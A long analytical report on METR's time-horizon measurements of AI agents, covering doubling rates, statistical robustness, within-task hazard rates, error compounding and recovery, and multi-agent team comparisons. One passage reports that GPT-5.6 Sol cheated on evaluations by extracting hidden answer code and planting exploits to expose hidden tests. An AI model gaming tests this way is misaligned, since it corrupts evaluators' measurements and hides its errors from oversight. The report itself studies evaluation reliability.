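In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripled each year. On the larger suite METR released in January 2026, the horizon doubled about every 4.3 months after 2023, or grew about sevenfold each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that release, puts the recent pace higher, at about tenfold per year. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) takes up a sizable share of computing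 budgets.

The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a work week. The horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, which is again a factor of ten per year.

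That is faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. By March Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered her forecast much too conservative.

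The November update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. METR asked them to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But by Faisal's account, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few open-ended tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them.

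Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Because such judgment tasks lack a reliable test, developers can't easily train agents on them. An orchestrator also can't easily check a subagent's work on them, and Hora's method requires that check.

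### How firm the numbers are

The growth rate is better established than any single horizon, partly because the suites have few long tasks. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the enlarged suite had none over 30 hours. Once an agent passes most of a suite, few tasks remain to show where its curve crosses 50%. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

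The estimated horizon for a strong model also depends on its results on very short tasks. In a note on its statistical methods, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless errors there make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the estimated horizon.

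A few tasks at the long end can matter just as much. METR has published about 15% of its suite, and when it left those tasks out, the Opus 4.6 horizon fell by 40%. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that four in five individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four in five expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in a noisy list are more likely to be overestimated than underestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. This affects the November suite more because most of its human times are estimates. A task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take 10 or 160. Such errors partly cancel out over many tasks, unless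 the people making the estimates tend to err in the same direction.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time is stable because it depends on the ratios between models' horizons. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and those ratios stay the same.

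METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth rate would be higher than the measured one.

The table lists how far other changes in the analysis move the 50% horizon.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit other reasonable curves | Recent models fall by up to 35% | METR |
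| Cap all human times at eight hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% | METR |
| Correct for random noise in human times | Leading models fall by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible | METR |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Assume a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction | ErnestScribbler |

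Some corrections raise the horizons and others lower them. Including failed attempts raises them, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer than those who finished, so counting only successes underestimates how long the tasks take.

Cheating changes the estimate much more than any of these. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the old suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards those runs, several informative long tasks have no data left, and the estimate becomes 71 hours, with an interval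 from 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The episode also weakens an assumption behind the earlier arithmetic on checks, that passing a program's test suite is a reliable sign of a right answer. An agent that searches for weaknesses in the tests can make its errors harder to catch than random ones.

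Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They replaced this straight-line relation with a spline, a flexible curve, which they estimated jointly for 26 AI models. They also fitted a version that gives each task its own difficulty, using methods that psychologists developed for scoring exams. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

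The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result casts doubt on using the time a task takes humans as a stand-in for its number of steps. Agents fail 30-minute tasks hardly more often than 2-minute ones, even though the longer tasks presumably have many more steps. If each step carried the same risk, agents would fail the longer tasks much more often.

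A good fit also doesn't show why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical problems and compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time people take. The two curves produced similar rankings of the models and similar horizons. The paper describes such horizons as benchmark-specific summaries that depend on the choice of people and problems. To learn how the risk of failure changes during a task, researchers have fitted survival models to METR's data.

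### Long work by a single agent

METR counts work as one task only if nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces. By this definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for particular facts isn't a long task either, because many people could do it in parallel. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

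In Thompson's terms, the definition excludes pooled interdependence and keeps work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Debugging can also involve reciprocal interdependence, since a fix in one module may force a change in another. But a single agent makes both changes, so it needs no messages or handoffs. The trend therefore mostly tracks sequential work by one agent. It doesn't include coordination overhead between agents, and a team's horizon could grow faster or more slowly.

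The definition also means that we can't add up the hours of separate parts and read the success rate for the total off METR's curve. Suppose each of the ten country studies in the heat pump report would take a person four hours, and the ministry's agent has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The studies add up to 40 hours of human work, but if the agent's failures are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.8^10, or about 11%, rather than 50%.

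METR's tasks are also self-contained. The instructions define success, and nobody has to ask a colleague for a missing figure or wait for approval. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, since an experienced employee who knows the project might well be quicker. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score.

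Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) use organization theory in *Harder Than the Task* to describe what such tasks leave out. They call a task technically difficult if it is hard even when the objective, the inputs and the authority to act are given. It is organizationally difficult if someone must first find those things, reconcile them or get them from others. Their example is a human resources employee who must determine the official service dates of a group of employees after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of it may be confidential or contradictory, and a deadline makes it important whom the employee asks first.

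Either kind of difficulty can occur without the other. A complex engineering problem with a complete specification is technically hard but organizationally easy. The number of people involved doesn't by itself determine how hard a task is organizationally, which agrees with Thompson's account of pooled work.

Barres and colleagues then labelled 522 prominent AI benchmarks according to six organizational conditions:

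- dependence between activities
- information spread among several people
- divided authority
- constraints of timing
- conflicting interests
- circumstances that change while the work is under way

Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23%, are described as including any of the six conditions. Even that figure is a generous measure of coverage, because it counts a benchmark whether or not it has separate results for those conditions. In these benchmarks, authority is usually a written policy, and distributed information is usually a set of documents that the agent has to reconcile. Almost none involve work with colleagues.

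Barres and Barton, two of the four authors, work for Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made training data and evaluations. Mercor stands to gain if developers decide they need new kinds of benchmarks, which is a reason for some caution about the recommendation to build them. This interest matters less for the count, because other researchers can check it against the benchmarks' descriptions, although the labels require judgment. Barres and colleagues also accept that a benchmark sometimes has to hold organizational conditions constant to isolate technical ability. METR's suite does so, which is sensible for comparing models but means the suite cannot test the forecast about splitting reciprocal work between agents.

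Agents do less well in real workplaces than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on the tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He put the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

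Those ratios are less reliable than they look. The longer horizons are extrapolated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon for assigned work is also very sensitive to impossible requests. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length.

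A smaller test supports the same conclusion without extrapolating. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Organizational difficulty could explain part of these shortfalls, but so could ordinary technical failure or stricter grading. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving an agent the same task twice, once with every input in the prompt and once with the inputs spread among colleagues the agent has to ask.

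## Whether agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on

METR's curve shows how often agents finish tasks of a given length, but not when in a task they fail. An agent's risk of failure might stay constant, fall once it has understood the task, or rise as small mistakes pile up. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines last, calls this risk the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. Time here, as in METR's work, means how long the work would take a skilled human.

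### A half-life for each agent

The simplest possibility is that the hazard rate never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption explained METR's original results about as well as METR's own curve did, although it needs one number per agent instead of two. If an agent has a 50% horizon of h, its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

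S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so h is the agent's half-life. The formula is p^n again, with n counting minutes of human work instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If the failure rate is constant, the half-life also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. The ratio for the later Claude Opus 4.6 is about a tenth, which is much harder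 to reconcile with a constant failure rate.

If the hazard is constant, doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate per hour of human work. An agent with a 12-hour half-life has a 5.6% chance of failing in each hour of human work, and one with a 24-hour half-life has a 2.8% chance. A constant hazard would explain why METR found the 50% and 80% horizons doubling at the same pace. It also implies that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That is more than three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, and about 22 months if they double every 3.6 months.

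Ord offered the half-life as a starting hypothesis and had not tested it formally against METR's curve. He also noticed that it didn't fit human performance. People succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. Under a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) He suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the average might combine people of different ability.

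### An apparent fall in the hazard rate

The analysis that changed Ord's mind came from Gus Hamilton in January 2026. As Ord recounts in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, posted in February 2026, Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next-simplest model in survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for an ageing machine. If k is below 1, the hazard falls. With a k of 0.6, for example, it drops by 24% each time the length of work the agent has completed doubles.

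Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for humans. The estimate was significantly below 1 for every model, which led Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The table shows what the three values of k imply for workers who all have the same 50% horizon.

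| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 | Success if k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low k raises an agent's chance of success on very long tasks but lowers it on very short ones. An agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes under a constant hazard, but only about half a minute if k is 0.6. These figures are uncertain, because METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and the two diverge at the extremes. Fitted to the same data, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes nobody yet knows the 99% horizons.

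In Hamilton's fits, k hardly changed as models improved over the years. The improvement came from changes in s, which lower the hazard at all times by the same factor. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human k than other agents, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon only average. But its k was similar to theirs, which puzzled him. He suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy.

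### Easy and hard tasks in one average

The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even when it is constant within each one. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent then finishes 56% of the two-hour tasks and 41% of the four-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across the set, the agent would finish only 31% of the four-hour tasks (56% squared). The hazard across the set falls because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks by the fourth hour, so the average from then on reflects mainly the easy ones.

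Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and demographers have known about the effect since the 1970s. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calculated how much it weakens the usual reading of METR's curves. In his model, every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape parameter, k, multiplied by the task's hidden difficulty. A curve with a k of 0.6 across tasks can then come from any within-task k of 0.6 or more, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Hamilton's estimates therefore give only a lower bound on the within-task k. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53.

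METR's curve has the same weakness. Its slope, β, is also a lower bound on the within-task k. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is below 1, and a falling, constant or rising hazard could produce the same curve. When the ratio is more than a quarter, only a rising hazard could. So in this model, a horizon curve can sometimes show that the hazard rises within tasks, but it can never show that the hazard falls, however many tasks METR adds.

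The argument applies to people too. Their k of 0.37 may be weak evidence of how they recover from mistakes, because the human data pool tasks of different difficulty and workers of different skill.

### What repeated runs add

METR's suite mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length, as repeated runs on the same task show. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every run and failed another third on every run. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the odds of success had depended only on how long the task takes humans.

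Zhao uses this agreement to estimate k. Suppose a task's difficulty multiplies the hazard by Z, so that one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which equals the probability that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Because this equality holds for every Z, it also holds for the average over tasks.

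If the hazard is constant, passing a one-hour task twice in a row is as hard as passing a two-hour task once. The equivalent single task is 1.4 hours long if the hazard rises with a k of 2, and 3.2 hours long if it falls with a k of 0.6.

GPT-5's results allow a rough check. If each run has a 50% chance of success on the third of its tasks with mixed results, two runs both succeed on 1/3 + 1/12, or 42%, of the tasks near its horizon. On the curve that Zhao fitted to METR's older data, GPT-5's single-run success falls to 42% at about 1.35 times the horizon. With a constant hazard, it would fall to that level at twice the horizon, so the hazard seems to rise. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría that compared single runs with sets of four. The horizon for succeeding on all four runs was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make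 it four times shorter.

Zhao's full reanalysis covers METR's two public releases of run data. Across more than 600 combinations of model and method, he found no 95% confidence interval entirely on the side of a falling hazard. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, all five in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one had intervals entirely on the side of a rising hazard in the main analysis.

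The newer result is fragile. Runs that METR launched together may share a technical fault, which would make them agree more and push the estimate towards a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, he had enough data for five of the ten newer models, and three of those five still showed a rise. When he kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten did. The older result held up better. All five of the older models showed a rise in the first check, and three did in the second.

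### The same steps in a longer task

Reading k as a change in risk during a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Suppose one-hour and two-hour tasks vary equally in difficulty, and an agent finishes 80% of the one-hour tasks and 50% of the two-hour tasks. If the assumption holds, the agent gets through the first hour of a two-hour task 80% of the time and, when it does, gets through the second 62.5% of the time, so the hazard rises. But if two-hour tasks are harder from the start, the agent could get through each hour about 71% of the time, which would give the same final success rate with a constant hazard.

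METR's data record only whether a run succeeded in the end, and each task has only one length. Zhao proves that as long as success falls with task length in the ordinary way, no statistical method can use such data to tell these two cases apart.

He therefore tested the assumption on a task whose length he could control. The model starts with a digit and does a chain of small calculations, each multiplying the previous value by one number and adding another. The prompt lists the numbers to multiply by and the numbers to add, and the model reports every value along the way. A 24-step task is exactly the first half of a 48-step task. Zhao ran four experiments, each on 100 new chains with eight runs per chain at each length. He fixed his main hypotheses and analyses in advance but did not file them with an outside registry.

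Three of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. In the first, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The gap was between 9 and 16 percentage points in all three experiments. In the fourth, which used gpt-oss-20b and lengths of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points. The assumption failed in all four experiments, even though the steps being compared were identical.

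Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao gave it lists of 48 numbers but asked for only the first 24 values, accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with lists of 24, although the longer lists added only 144 tokens. Asking for all 48 values made no clear further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect, and asking for more values also lowered accuracy. Similarly, in the heat pump report, a brief that covers ten countries might make an agent worse at the first country before it has done any work.

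Zhao also compared the first and second halves of the same long runs, which doesn't require the prefix assumption, and found that at least some chains became riskier as they went on. If the second half of a chain is no riskier than the first, the chance of finishing the chain is at least the square of the chance of reaching the middle. The actual success rate was below this minimum by about 50 percentage points in the first experiment and by 13 with gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao set the second half as a new task and supplied the correct middle value, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell back to that of a short task.

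The experiments also show that estimating k from final results alone can inflate it. In one experiment, this gave a k of 7.45, while the same method applied within runs gave 4.20. The rising hazards in METR's data could be inflated in the same way. But both models are small, and arithmetic chains are very different from agentic work, so the size of any such bias in METR's suite is unknown. Evaluators could measure it by writing tasks of different lengths with the same beginning and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

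### Errors that lead to more errors

One reason the hazard might rise is that mistakes already in an agent's context cause further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests this with a running sum. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to the total.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still declined, although an early mistake didn't automatically count against later turns.

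This decline could come from the longer context or from the errors in it. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models lost less accuracy to length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. However, larger size did not prevent the drop caused by errors in the history.

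Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to earlier answers. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less inclined to continue a pattern in the text. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped much less, because the rechecking used up the context and introduced new errors. Dropping old turns from the context worked well, but only because this task requires nothing from the past except the current total.

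Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six without reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432 and GPT-5 could do 2,176 with it.

The kind of step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had Qwen3 models keep a written counter that rises by one at each step, and the counter held up where the running sum had failed. Unrelated work in the same context may therefore not disturb a simple step much. However, inserted blocks of text damaged the counter more than the model's handling of the current item.

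Reasoning may not protect newer models in every situation. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last with limited reasoning. They put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and asked the same question again. Performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and by 40% on coding. In small open models, the loss grew as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

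The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. In the running-sum test, each turn has a new question, and a model can ignore its old answers. Nam and colleagues repeated a question with a wrong answer to it already visible, so the model could copy that answer. An agent that returns to a bug it has already failed to fix is in a similar position. Nam and colleagues reduced the effect by training small models on conversations containing artificial mistakes, so part of the weakness comes from how developers train models.

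Evidence from ordinary agent runs also supports this, but less conclusively. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled this effect, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compares first mistakes with all mistakes. Faulty reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Many wrong actions may therefore result from an earlier bad plan. Errors would then spread differently than in the running sum, because an agent can carry out a bad plan correctly and still take wrong actions.

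None of this explains the rise in Zhao's chains. He counted the risk of a first wrong value, so every run still in the count had no earlier errors. Past errors can raise the hazard of a whole task only if the task can still succeed after the first error, as agentic tasks often can.

### Recovery

When a first error isn't fatal, the hazard depends on how well the agent recovers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q, while in a contaminated run the agent clears the error with probability r or the run fails with probability b. In the paper's example, q is 3% and b is 5%. A run then has an 11% chance of surviving 100 steps if the agent never recovers, 44% if r is 10%, and 77% if r is 50%.

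The hazard in this model starts at zero, because a run has to pick up an error before it can fail. It then climbs and levels off, at 3% per step without recovery and about 0.3% if r is 50%. Steady recovery therefore lowers the hazard but doesn't make it decline as the task goes on. A declining hazard would require something else, such as an agent that gets better at fixing errors during the run, or tasks whose hardest part comes first. This weakens the idea that a low k indicates good error correction, even if we ignore the mixture of tasks.

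Some evidence suggests that agents get better at recovering from errors. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. In the study's 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Partial recovery apparently brought no benefit, although harder tasks probably also produced errors that were harder to fix.

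Agents recover much more easily when something signals the error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, every agent that faced starvation eventually found food, and every agent whose building site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. The agents did worse at remembering details from instructions they had read long before, when no error message reminded them.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studies silent errors in office-style work across several computer applications. Agents had to resume runs they had already sent off course, with no hint of what was wrong. GPT-5.5 rescued 21.7% of these runs and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 23.7%, while no open model exceeded 4.6%. Getting better at ordinary tasks doesn't seem to make a model better at recovery. Further training on successful runs raised one model's clean-start success rate from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery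 rate stayed at 0.35%. After training aimed at recovery, a 35-billion-parameter model rescued more of Kimi-K3's failed runs than Kimi-K3 did, although Kimi-K3 was far better from a clean start.

### Using the curve in a forecast

The accounts predict different hazards within a task, and an evaluator would need different measurements to recognise them.

| What happens during a task | Hazard within the task | Measurement that would identify it |
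|---|---|---|
| Steps fail independently | Constant | The same failure rate between successive checkpoints |
| The agent makes errors and recovers at a steady rate | Rises at first, then constant | Errors that appear at one checkpoint and are gone by the next |
| The agent learns from its errors, or the hardest part comes first | Falls | Lower failure rates between later checkpoints of the same task |
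| Past errors or a growing context make later steps harder | Rises | Higher accuracy after an experimenter cleans or shortens the history |

If each step succeeds or fails independently, agents should show the constant half-life that Ord describes. Steady recovery from errors would produce roughly the same pattern, so success rates alone can't distinguish an agent that seldom errs from one that errs often and repairs the damage. Hamilton's curve doesn't rule out independent steps or steady recovery, because a mix of tasks would produce the same curve under either. METR's repeated runs favour a failure rate that rises during the task for the strongest models Zhao analysed, but the results could be the same if longer tasks are harder from the start.

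The reason agents fail more often on longer tasks matters for forecasting the rest of a job already under way, but not for forecasting a new task from the same mix that METR tested. If the housing ministry has a new four-hour task from that mix, it can read the chance of success from the fitted curve. The agent that faces easy tasks with a ten-hour half-life and hard ones with a one-hour half-life finishes 41% of four-hour tasks, so it has a 17% chance of finishing two unrelated ones. But if a check confirms that its first four hours on an eight-hour job are sound, the job is probably an easy one, and the agent has a 70% chance of finishing the rest.

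## A controlled comparison of 260 agent configurations

The curves so far describe one agent working alone. If the housing ministry splits its job among several agents, it also needs to know how that changes the chance of success. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same models, prompts and tools throughout.

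Researchers from Google and MIT posted the study in December 2025 and later expanded it to 260 configurations on six benchmarks. A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. Many accounts still quote the older figures of 180 configurations on four benchmarks, which appear in the Google Research post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026).

### Five arrangements and six benchmarks

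The five arrangements differ in who talks to whom:

- **Single:** one agent does the whole task.
- **Independent:** three agents work without exchanging messages, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator directs three subagents over up to five rounds.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the subagents, which also exchange some messages with each other.

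Finance Agent has 50 questions that would each take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. BrowseComp-Plus, PlanCraft and WorkBench have 100 tasks each. The tasks involve finding facts scattered over several websites in BrowseComp-Plus, crafting items in the game Minecraft in PlanCraft, and doing office chores such as scheduling and email in WorkBench. The researchers used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work) because these two benchmarks are expensive to run.

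The comparison covered three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest from each company were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models now outperform all nine.

### Financial analysis and Minecraft crafting

Finance Agent and PlanCraft are well suited to testing Thompson's ranking because Finance Agent consists largely of pooled work and PlanCraft largely of sequential work. On Finance Agent, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralized teams 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and the four kinds of team between 17.0% and 34.6%, relative losses of 70% to 39%.

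Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with traces, which are records of what the agents did. One PlanCraft task is to craft a diorite wall. A single agent does this in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into a two-by-three grid and crafting the wall. In the centralized team, one subagent researches the recipe, another checks the inventory and a third does the crafting. But the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two subagents add messages but do no useful work.

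The Finance Agent example concerns a merger. A single agent searches the news, then company filings, then spends turns three to seven following leads one at a time, and covers too little. In the centralized team, one subagent researches news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. They don't have to wait for each other, and the orchestrator combines their findings.

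Independent teams also did well on Finance Agent. Their relative gain was 57%, about 70% of the centralized teams' gain, although their members exchanged no messages. Thompson's theory would predict this for pooled work.

The PlanCraft result is harder to interpret. In the trace, two of the three subagents had nothing useful to pass on, which points to a bad division of the task more than to harm from sequential dependence. A sensible orchestrator would have given the whole job to one subagent. The losses therefore show the effect of an arrangement that forces an unnecessary split.

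The researchers also classified the tasks partly by their results, because their complexity score for each benchmark takes into account how much performance teams lost on it. Even so, Finance Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score (0.407 and 0.419), and the researchers attribute their opposite outcomes to how well each task can be divided. For a stricter test of Thompson's theory, they would have needed to label the tasks before running them.

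Kim and colleagues calculated a single coordination overhead figure for each arrangement and applied it to all six benchmarks, so the study can't show whether financial analysis took less coordination than crafting. They also didn't choose any of the benchmarks to represent reciprocal work, so the study doesn't test the top of Thompson's ranking.

### The other four benchmarks

Results elsewhere were less dramatic. The table gives relative changes from the single agent's success rate.

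| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
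| PlanCraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and kinds of team. That average depends heavily on Finance Agent. The mean for the other five benchmarks is about −15%.

Kim and colleagues' explanations for individual benchmarks are rather flexible. They describe SWE-bench work as decomposable, which should favour teams, but every kind of team did worse than a single agent. They attribute this to the high success rate of single agents, which leaves little room for improvement. On Terminal-Bench, single agents did badly and left plenty of room for improvement, but three of the four kinds of team did even worse. They suggest that an orchestrator has little to contribute there because the benchmark offers only two tools. Elsewhere they argue that *many* tools put teams at a disadvantage. Both effects could be real, but six benchmarks are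 too few to establish either.

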